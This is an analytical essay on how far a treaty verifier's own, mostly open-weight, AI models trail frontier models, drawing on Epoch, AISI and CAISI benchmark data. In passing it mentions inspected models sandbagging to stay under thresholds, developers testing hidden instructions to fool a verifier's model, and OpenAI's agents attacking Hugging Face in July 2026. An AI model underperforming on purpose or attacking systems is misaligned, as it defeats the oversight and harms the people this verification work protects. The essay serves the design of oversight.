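# How far behind the frontier a verifier's own AI models can safely lag

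## What a verifier would use its own AI models for

A verifier is a body that checks whether AI developers keep to an agreement or rule, such as a treaty inspectorate, a national regulator or an auditing firm with legal powers. It has to read far more than its staff can get through, so it will probably use AI models for much of the reading. It has good reasons to want those models on its own machines, but the models it can hold there are usually weaker than the ones it has to judge.

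Suppose an agreement forbids developers from building a model that can break into a company's network and take it over without human help. Eight inspectors have a month to decide whether one developer has complied. The developer gives them the logs of its training runs, the code that trained and tested the model, and a 400-page safety report. It also gives them transcripts of 100,000 sessions in which the model worked as an agent, taking actions with software tools over many steps. If the inspectors only read transcripts, at five minutes each, they would finish about 15,000.

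Real volumes could be much larger. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states such as the United States and China might check each other's data centres, predicts that a verifier would screen millions of workloads a day even with sparse sampling. The draft's sample rules include a duty to register AI systems during and after training, a ban on running unapproved systems even in-house, and a list of forbidden uses.

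### The jobs

Most of the work is sorting and reading. A model goes through the hundred thousand transcripts, sets aside those that have nothing to do with networks, and passes a few hundred to people with a note on why it chose them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list several such jobs. For instance, a trusted model could classify camera footage from data centres, or a small classifier could check every input and output of a deployed model. They think such a classifier would cost less than a tenth as much as running the model it checks.

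AI models perform less uniformly at code review. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Most of the agents caught well-known flaws, such as a missing access check, but consistently missed flaws specific to one project's logic. The paper recommends using the agents as a first filter before human review, and it found that they improve when a person supplies context. It dates from March 2026, and newer models can probably catch more of these flaws. The difference still matters for the inspectors above, because training code that lacks a standard safeguard is a familiar pattern, while a setting that quietly disables the safeguard for one run out of forty is specific to that developer's code.

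The inspectors will also want tests that the developer did not choose. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "Evaluations Bot", designed jointly by two countries, that tests each country's models inside a data centre both trust. In this job the verifier's model has to test a stronger model directly. It has to write tasks hard enough to bring out the forbidden ability, grade answers that it might not have been able to produce itself, and detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance to stay under a threshold.

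The safety report has to be read differently because it is an argument that the developer's model cannot carry out an attack, based on the model having failed a set of tests and those tests covering the ways an attack could happen. The verifier's model would list the report's claims, find the log or test result behind each one, and judge whether that result is strong enough to support the claim. A single step may be wrong even if every sentence around it is true. For example, the developer may have run the decisive test with a tenth of the computing budget that a real attacker would have.

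A verifier would also use its models to search for what the developer did not hand over. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this the completeness problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* and consider it one of the main obstacles to high-confidence audits. Small acts can have large consequences. For example, someone can switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a data centre on a USB stick. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks, showing that the declared uses of computing power comply and showing that no undeclared uses exist.

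A model can help find omissions only where they leave a trace, such as a gap between the computing work a developer declares and what its chips could have done. Inspectors can calculate this gap, which limits the size of any hidden training run. But as Scher and Thiergart point out, a developer may innocently declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A model that doesn't account for this will raise a false alarm, but if it always attributes the discrepancy to repeated calculations, computing equal to half the declared amount could go unexplained.

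### Why not rent the best model?

If ability were all that mattered, a verifier should pay for the best commercial model. The most capable models have consistently been closed, meaning that only the developer holds the weights and everyone else sends questions to the developer's service. A verifier's own model is one whose weights it holds and runs on computers it controls. Today that mostly means an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, but a model built by a state would also qualify, as would a closed model whose developer gave the verifier a copy of the weights.

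Confidentiality is the most obvious reason for a verifier to hold the weights of the models it uses. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative note that checking whether a developer follows AI regulations may require the detailed content of its computations, including data and code. If inspectors feed that material to a closed model, they give one company's secrets to another, quite possibly a rival. Human readers are also a risk because, as an article in Lawfare points out, inspectors can later recall what they saw, whereas engineers can design code to keep and transmit only what the job requires.

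*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype along these lines. An open-weight model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that outsiders cannot see into and that proves exactly which program ran. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the questions and the output, which can be as small as a single yes or no. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) makes the general argument that a capable model under tight constraints can stand in for the trusted third party that two rivals lack. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets out six requirements for such systems, the first of which is that the model performs its task correctly. Sealed hardware does not help meet that requirement, because it proves which model gave the answer even when a weak model gets the answer wrong.

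Independence matters most when the verifier is inspecting the company that supplies its model, which would happen often because there are so few frontier developers. The supplier could see the inspectors' questions and which of its rivals they were asking about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence and to choose their own methods, and a rented model fits badly with both.

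Refusals are a more ordinary problem. Inspectors of a cyber limit must constantly ask models about attacks, and developers of closed models use filters and bans to stop such requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models rarely refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally turned down a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. AISI also counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or withdraw an open model once it is in use. This has some legal importance for a verifier, because Brundage and colleagues ask that a second auditor be able to reproduce the key steps of an audit, and nobody can reproduce a finding made with a model that its provider has since replaced.

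A verifier gives up some ability by using an open-weight model, and a cheating developer can download the same model and test disguises or hidden instructions on it in private until one works. A reader of *Auditor in a box* suggested using five models with secret weights, each from an auditing company in a different country, and releasing a finding only by majority vote. That would make it harder for the developer to practise, but someone would have to build five competent models.

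A state might admit a weaker model to its data centres more readily than a stronger one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that better AI analytics let a verifier detect more, but also let it incidentally infer more about matters outside the agreement. Sealed hardware with a one-bit output addresses much of this concern without requiring a weaker model.

How much a verifier needs open weights also depends on who the verifier is. AMC Insights (2026) reports that the parties inspect each other in 95% of the bilateral treaties in its dataset. American inspectors under such a treaty could perhaps ask an American company for the weights of its best model, but a new inspectorate set up by a treaty would have no home country whose companies it could ask.

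### Lag and gap

The frontier is the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The narrower definition is better for measuring how far behind a model is, because under the broader one a verifier's model could trail by eleven months and still count as frontier.

The lag is the time, in months, since the frontier was at the verifier's model's current level of ability. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the verifier's model and the frontier at the same date. On a chart of ability against date, the frontier is a rising line and the verifier's model is a point below it. The lag is the horizontal distance from the point to the line, and the gap is the vertical distance. Depending on the measure, the gap is expressed in index points, odds of success,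 or the length of task that each model can complete.

Suppose the frontier scores 100 in January, 110 in July and 130 the following January, and the verifier's model scores 110 on that last date. The lag is six months and the gap is 20 points. At its earlier pace, the frontier would have reached only 120, and the same lag would have meant a gap of 10 points. If F(t) is the frontier's ability at date t and m is the ability of the verifier's model, the gap today is F(today) − m, and the lag is the time since the date s at which F(s) = m. With steady progress of r points a month, the gap is r times the lag in months. When progress speeds up, the gap grows even if the lag stays constant, so a verifier cannot work out what its model will miss from the lag alone.

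Lag can also be measured backward, as the age of the frontier that today's open models match, or forward, as the time until open models match today's frontier. AISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, a backward lag of four months on that skill. In February, nobody could have known that the forward lag for Opus 4.6 would be four months. Two closed models that followed in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

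Only the backward-looking lag can be measured now. The forward-looking lag can only be forecast until a matching open model is released. Treaty planners would like to know the forward-looking lag because it would tell them when their inspectors will have a model as good as the systems they are inspecting today. Measurements also usually compare open models with the public frontier, the best released models, but a developer may have a stronger model in-house.

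### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is something that the verifier's older model misses but a frontier model would detect with the same evidence, tools and budget. To test whether a missed violation was a blind spot, one can rerun the search on the same inspectors' file with the frontier model in place of the verifier's own, changing nothing else. If the frontier model finds the violation, it was a blind spot. If not, the miss had another cause, or no model of that date could have found the violation.

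Many failures have causes other than a weak model. *Auditor in a box* makes this distinction: "Some questions are an intelligence problem; others are an access problem." Its example is a model that has to work out how a developer's scheduling software allocates computing power without the necessary background information. A more capable model with the same information would also fail. Shortages of time and staff matter in the same way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had three researchers and six days, and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. Better software would not have removed those limits.

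Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments that separate these causes. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things independently: how much of the target model's internals the auditor had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who reported its model's answer to a different input. For detecting lies by language models, one layer of internal access brought most of the benefit, and a larger auditor helped only modestly. On kinds of lie that were not in the auditor's training, the condition most like a blind spot, more access did not always help, but a larger auditor still did. However, the lie detectors had at most 30,000 parameters, so the experiment is very different from a language model reading a developer's files.

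A verifier without access to a frontier model cannot run the swap right away. If it has kept the evidence, or required the developer to keep it, it can run a later version of the swap by rereading that evidence with its next model.

### How many misses an agreement can bear

Whether a given lag is safe depends on the rate of misses the agreement can tolerate, which varies greatly between violations. Scher and Thiergart argue that a classifier watching a deployed model can miss most bad queries, because a useful violation takes many of them and one confirmed catch is enough. If a forbidden project needs 1,000 queries and the classifier has a 1% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses them all is 0.99^1000, or roughly one in 23,000. But this assumes that the misses are independent, and blind spots are likely to repeat. A model that does not recognise an attack disguised as routine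 maintenance will miss it every time. The calculation also does not apply to a violation that happens only once, such as the theft on a USB stick.

A verifier can deter cheating without catching every violation. The draft on compute verification uses a condition from cryptography, under which a party that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the loss is ten times the gain, any detection rate above one in ten is enough.

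False alarms are the opposite problem. A model that screens a million workloads a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand makes a thousand false accusations a day. The draft warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate breach. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raised the opposite danger, that a cheater could point to the many false flags and persuade the verifier to ignore them all. *Auditor in a box* proposes appeals. A wrongly accused party has evidence that clears it and every reason to produce it, so the verifier can set its model to over-report. That seems right for a few flags a week, but at a thousand a day a model would have to judge the appeals too.

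For any number of alarms the inspectors can handle, a weaker model will generally miss more violations. How much this matters depends on the rule. For the eight inspectors, missing one model that can take over company networks would be worse than losing a thousand hours to false leads, so they should accept a great many alarms to avoid it. Spending those hours to enforce a rule about filing registration papers on time would be a waste, because a missed violation does little harm.

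## How far open-weight models trail closed ones on benchmark collections

The lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones is a reasonable first estimate of a verifier's own lag. Estimates of this gap for 2026 range from about three to ten months. They differ mostly because they use different tests and different standards for how close an open model's score must be to count as caught up.

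### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Once most strong models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and older models score near zero on a replacement hard enough for the new ones. Few benchmarks are therefore useful for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the non-profit research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that if enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Two models can then be ranked even if they never took the same test.

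Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a model's expected score on it is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

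A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone, without using a model's release date or the computing power that went into it. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original version. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

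The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. But the formula converts a gap in points into odds of success. A lead of 8 points multiplies the odds by e^(8α), where α is the benchmark's slope. That is about 1.9 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 5.4 on one with ARC-AGI's, so where the weaker model gets half the questions right, the stronger one should get 65% on the first and 84% on the second. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was new, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

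These comparisons treat ability as one quantity. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can excel in its field and still get a low ECI. A verifier can therefore use the index to judge how well a model reads a developer's training logs only to the extent that this skill correlates with the skills the benchmarks test.

### From a year to four months

In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about one year. According to TIME, Epoch's main example was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

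In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a much shorter lag. It used the ECI to compare the best open-weight and closed models since January 2023 and found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 ECI points (0 to 14).

Some of the apparent two-thirds drop in open developers' lag over a year comes from how the lag was measured. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and only a month old, while the other account put Llama 16 months behind. The estimates can differ this much because the frontier had barely moved, rising in Epoch AI's later figures from 126 points for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. When the frontier is that flat, an error of three points in an open model's score can change its lag by a year.

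Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Each day's lag is the time since that date.

The test of "significantly better" is lenient towards open models. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must instead have the higher score in the main estimate, the average lag is six months. A verifier should probably plan for six months, since a model that comes out ahead in only 5% of recalculations is hard to regard as the closed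 model's equal.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because four months lies within the earlier interval, and the earlier average covers almost three years while the later one covers five months.

### One model, worked through

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In the table Epoch AI published with its May estimate, Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6 (90% interval 148.4 to 159.3). The first closed model with at least that score was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5 (150.8 to 161.4). Google DeepMind released it on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 lagged by five months on the day of its release.

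Kimi K2.6 trails GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, by 7.8 points. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 points (155.8 to 167.5). The two models' intervals overlap, but they share most of the uncertainty. Every upper bound in this example is about eight points above the estimate, which suggests that the recalculations raise or lower all the scores together. The gap between two models is therefore more certain than either model's score.

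Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026. The comparison therefore puts open models about eight months of progress behind, which seems to conflict with a lag of four months.

The main reason is that the frontier moved unevenly. It stayed at about 150 points for more than three months after GPT-5, until Gemini 3 Pro arrived, then rose by more than nine points over the next five months. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly above GPT-5, so its lag is counted from November, when the frontier passed its score. The time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is counted from August, so it includes the whole flat period. At the steadier rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, 8 points would take about seven months.

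The 5% rule accounts for the rest. If the rule puts Kimi K2.6 level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scores less than two points higher, the lag shrinks from five months to a little over four. It is then measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

A verifier's lag also grows between releases. A verifier that installed Kimi K2.6 on release day and still used it on 28 May would have gone from lagging by five months to lagging by more than six.

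### Newer scores

Epoch AI's table from early September 2026 allows the same calculation for later models, including GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2.6. The lags below use the main estimates, without the 5% rule.

| Open-weight model | Table used | ECI (90% interval) | First closed model at or above it | Lag on announcement | Gap to the best closed model |
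|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | May 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months | 7.8 points (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | September 2026 | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months | 10.7 points (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | September 2026 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months | 10.5 points (Claude Fable 5) |
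| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | September 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.2 points (Claude Fable 5) |

The top two rows compare the same pair of models. Neither model changed, but the gap between them grew by three points, which is a large revision to a gap of eight. Epoch AI explains that it estimates all scores together, so new results for other models can shift old ones. It has also replaced the repeated recalculations with a different statistical method. The lag did not change, because both tables put Kimi K2.6 between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

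The lag can also change suddenly. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model in this table was GLM-5.2, which was by then almost eight months behind. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. A strong closed release can widen the gap just as suddenly.

But a verifier could not have used Kimi K3 that day. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted AISI on 20 July as still waiting for Moonshot to publish the weights. Kimi K3 also needs a lot of expensive hardware because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A verifier with ordinary machines would have to accept a smaller model and a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes its August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the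 frontier within a year or less.

Other collections of tests give different lags for the same model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured the lag on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. On that index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 is more than four points below GPT-5.4, and its lag is twice as long. Both indices average over many benchmarks, and neither one's method makes it clearly the better guide to inspection work.

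Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran most of their benchmarks themselves and chose a different set for each period of AI development. In the current period, which they say began with Claude Opus 4.5 because it worked reliably as an agent, Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each period. This trend rests on three periods, and it measures how long open models take to reach the model that opened a period, by which time the best closed models have improved further.

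### Tests that developers cannot see

Most of the benchmarks behind these figures are public, so any developer can read the questions. A May 2026 comparison separated nine public benchmarks from eight held-out ones, whose makers keep the questions from developers. It produced about 110 data points.

The method sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a threshold to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model to reach several thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight R1 in January 2025, and it reached several of the same thresholds, so each of these counts as a lag of 4.3 months in January 2025. The analysis leaves out a threshold if a model that was never tested on the benchmark would probably have reached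 it first. It also counts each pair of models only once per benchmark.

Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks, close to Epoch's result, and 8 to 10 months behind on the held-out ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The sets have no benchmarks in common, so a quirk of one or two tests is unlikely to explain the shared trend. The trend does conflict with the shrinking lag that Cloutier and colleagues report, and with yaroslavvb's finding that the lag peaked near 10 months around December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Because the evidence is mixed, a verifier should not count on the lag closing by itself.

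The difference between public and held-out tests matters more here because an inspector's files are very unlike public benchmarks. But the held-out figure has several weaknesses, most of which make the lag look longer than it is.

The lag measured on held-out benchmarks may be too long because of how evaluators run the open models. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing. These companies sometimes set up a model badly, so it scores below its real ability, a problem closed models don't have. It is unclear whether a verifier should correct for the difference, because it will run the weights itself and its staff can make the same mistakes.

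Luck also affects the measured lag, because the first model to reach a rung has often scored above its usual level. Benchmark makers usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at an early lucky score. This would lengthen the lag on public benchmarks too, so it can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of benchmark.

Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test questions before, probably helped closed models on two families of held-out tests, though it is usually a worry about open ones. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. Testing closed models on ARC-AGI required sending its puzzles through the developers' own services. If closed models gained from this exposure, they reached some score levels earlier than their ability warranted.

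The data also depend on some judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which rungs to keep, and humans overruled it only to include more. Many of the public scores come from the developers. Rungs that no open model has reached are not counted, and an open model that jumps several rungs at once adds some old delays to the result along with the recent one. The result is therefore closer to an average over time than to the lag on the day of a release.

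With these corrections, the true held-out lag may be somewhat under 8 to 10 months, but the estimate would have to be far off for the lag to be only four. A few other tests give lags in between. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On cyber tasks, covered in the next section, Clark reports an AISI figure of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's figure is 6 to 7.

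An older result from WeirdML is less favourable to open models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found in 2025 that no open-weight model had matched o1 on WeirdML's tasks 11 months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek closed the same gap in eight and a half months on a set that included competition mathematics and a collection of expert questions. Reading another company's training code for signs of a violation is probably more like WeirdML's deliberately strange tasks than like competition mathematics.

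### Why open models do better on public tests

A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and train its model on them without copying any questions. Cloutier and colleagues consider this easy. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do this more than closed ones, and gives this as a reason why its own estimate of the gap between them may be too low.

The index has limited protection against developers practising for particular benchmarks. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, practice that raises a model's score from 48% to 72% looks the same as a five-point gain in ECI. Results from other benchmarks will pull the overall score back down, unless the developer has practised for those too.

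Kimi K3 fits this explanation fairly well. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, by scaling01's count. On the ECI the two are almost level, with 157.3 points for Kimi K3 and 157.7 for Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35, but trails it by almost four points on the ECI. Part of the difference arises because Moonshot chose which results to show. Epoch AI tries to limit that problem by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish a model's result whether it is good or bad.

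However, held-out benchmarks also include some of the hardest and least familiar tests, such as the top level of FrontierMath. All three benchmarks that the 17-benchmark comparison classed as reasoning were held-out. Open models might do worse on held-out benchmarks mainly because the tasks are hard and unfamiliar, rather than because the questions are secret. To settle this, someone would have to write two matched sets of questions, publish only one, and compare models' scores on both a year later.

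On both readings, a verifier should ignore public rankings when it picks a model and test the candidates on old case files that no developer has seen, because inspection work is secret, hard and unusual. If practice on similar tasks raises a model's score so reliably, a verifier can also train an open-weight model on inspection exercises to shorten its lag on violations that resemble them. This training would help little with kinds of violations that nobody thought to include, which is where one would expect blind spots.

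*Narrower data.* The large closed developers have more varied training data than open developers, and more paying business customers whose complaints show where a model fails at real work. Closed developers may also care less about benchmark scores. If this is the cause, even held-out benchmarks overstate open models' relative ability, because every developer trains on tasks that are easy to turn into tests, and the lag on ordinary work would be longer than 8 to 10 months.

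The direct evidence for this is thin. Kimi K3 scores above Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around Fable, which a verifier could in principle build for an open model, and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. This is only one company's experience, but it agrees with the ECI, which puts Kimi K3 five points below Fable.

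This would be the most worrying of the three causes for inspection. A closed developer's engineers presumably use its models every day on the kind of training code and logs that inspectors have to read, and an outside developer cannot easily obtain such material. But a verifier receives a good deal of it during inspections. If the agreement let the verifier train its models on that material, it could close part of the gap itself, though developers would have obvious reasons to object.

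A developer can also send a stronger model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers, which is called distillation. This is far cheaper than discovering the underlying methods, and Cloutier and colleagues name it as one way open developers catch up.

Distillation helps explain why the lag is so short overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why open models do worse on held-out tests. If the questions used for distillation cover a wide range of work, it should help on secret tests as well as public ones. It would produce the observed difference only if developers chose questions that looked like public benchmarks, which would be another form of training towards the tests.

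The extent of distillation is disputed. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the claim and notes that experts raised objections. The dates give some reason to doubt the claim, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had time to improve a nearly finished model using Fable 5's answers, but hardly enough time to build one from them.

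On unfamiliar work, a distilled model should do best in the areas its makers asked its teacher about, and few makers will have asked about hidden training runs. It may also learn some of its teacher's mistakes. If a verifier used such a model to inspect the teacher's developer, the model might miss the same things the developer's own model misses.

Distillation also makes the lag depend on decisions a verifier does not control. After the accusation against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. If closed developers or the American government find a way to stop distillation, open models could fall further behind within one or two releases. Inspectors under a treaty written for a six-month lag would then have older models than its drafters expected.

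## Government tests of open-weight models, skill by skill

The UK government's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test open-weight models on tasks that they have partly written themselves, and they publish results for separate skills. In their 2026 tests, the best open-weight models nearly matched the best closed ones at competition mathematics, but trailed by four or five months on short hacking tasks and by about seven months or more on long ones. A verifier needs this breakdown because it will use its model for particular jobs, and an average over all skills can overstate the lag for one job and understate it for another.

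### CAISI's scale

CAISI's scale rests on the same idea as the ECI, but it rates single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and has no slopes. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI scales the scores as in chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten and a 200-point lead multiplies them by about three.

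Statisticians call this one-parameter item response theory, because it distinguishes tasks only by their difficulty. It assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, so if two models take the same tasks, their ratings depend on how many they solve (after weighting), not on which ones. A task with a faulty answer key counts as much as a good one. CAISI chose this simple version because it is easy to work with and predicts results well.

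CAISI gives every domain equal weight in the total score, and every benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise its 285 hacking puzzles would far outweigh its 30 problems from a mathematics olympiad programme. In the spring of 2026 the five domains were cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A verifier would surely not want mathematics to count for a fifth of the score it uses to choose a model, so it should look at the separate scores as well as the total.

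### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then. It scored 800 points, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI judged V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

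The margin of error adds little uncertainty to the eight-month lag. If GPT-5 was near 800 points, the frontier gained 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month, so an error of 28 points changes the lag by about two weeks.

The gap varies much more with the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, models rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and are scored on the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was about as wide on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%), and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking puzzles (32% against 71%).

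DeepSeek's own results showed a smaller gap, with V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI found the large gaps on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including the two that no developer could have trained on. CAISI had also committed to its full list of benchmarks before it saw any results, which DeepSeek presumably had not done.

Outsiders can still object to the eight-month figure, because CAISI is part of a government that wants to lead China in AI and they cannot inspect PortBench. However, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from an independent foundation and the hacking puzzles from Arizona State University's training platform, and both show a gap of similar size. CAISI also published results in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in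 ability and price.

CAISI may also have run the model badly. It downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers, much as a verifier would. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That check would not reveal a fault in how the model handled tools over a long task, which could have lowered its scores on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. But such a fault could hardly explain the low score on ARC-AGI-2.

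The strongest objection to the eight-month figure is that it averages over an arbitrary mix of domains. V4 Pro had no measurable lag in one domain and a long one in three others, so a different mix would have given a different number. Using other benchmarks, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months, or six under a stricter rule. The best reply is to focus on the pattern across skills, which doesn't depend on how the domains are weighted and is more useful than the average for choosing a code review model.

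### GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI published a fuller report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted for cyber skills, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The fall in the overall lag from eight months to six is partly real and partly due to a change in the tests. The July results include no abstract reasoning tests, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. The scores below are percentages from the two evaluations.

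| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 | 95 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing public code) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
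| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | not tested | 21 | not tested | 41 | 57 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | not tested | 63 | 79 | not tested |

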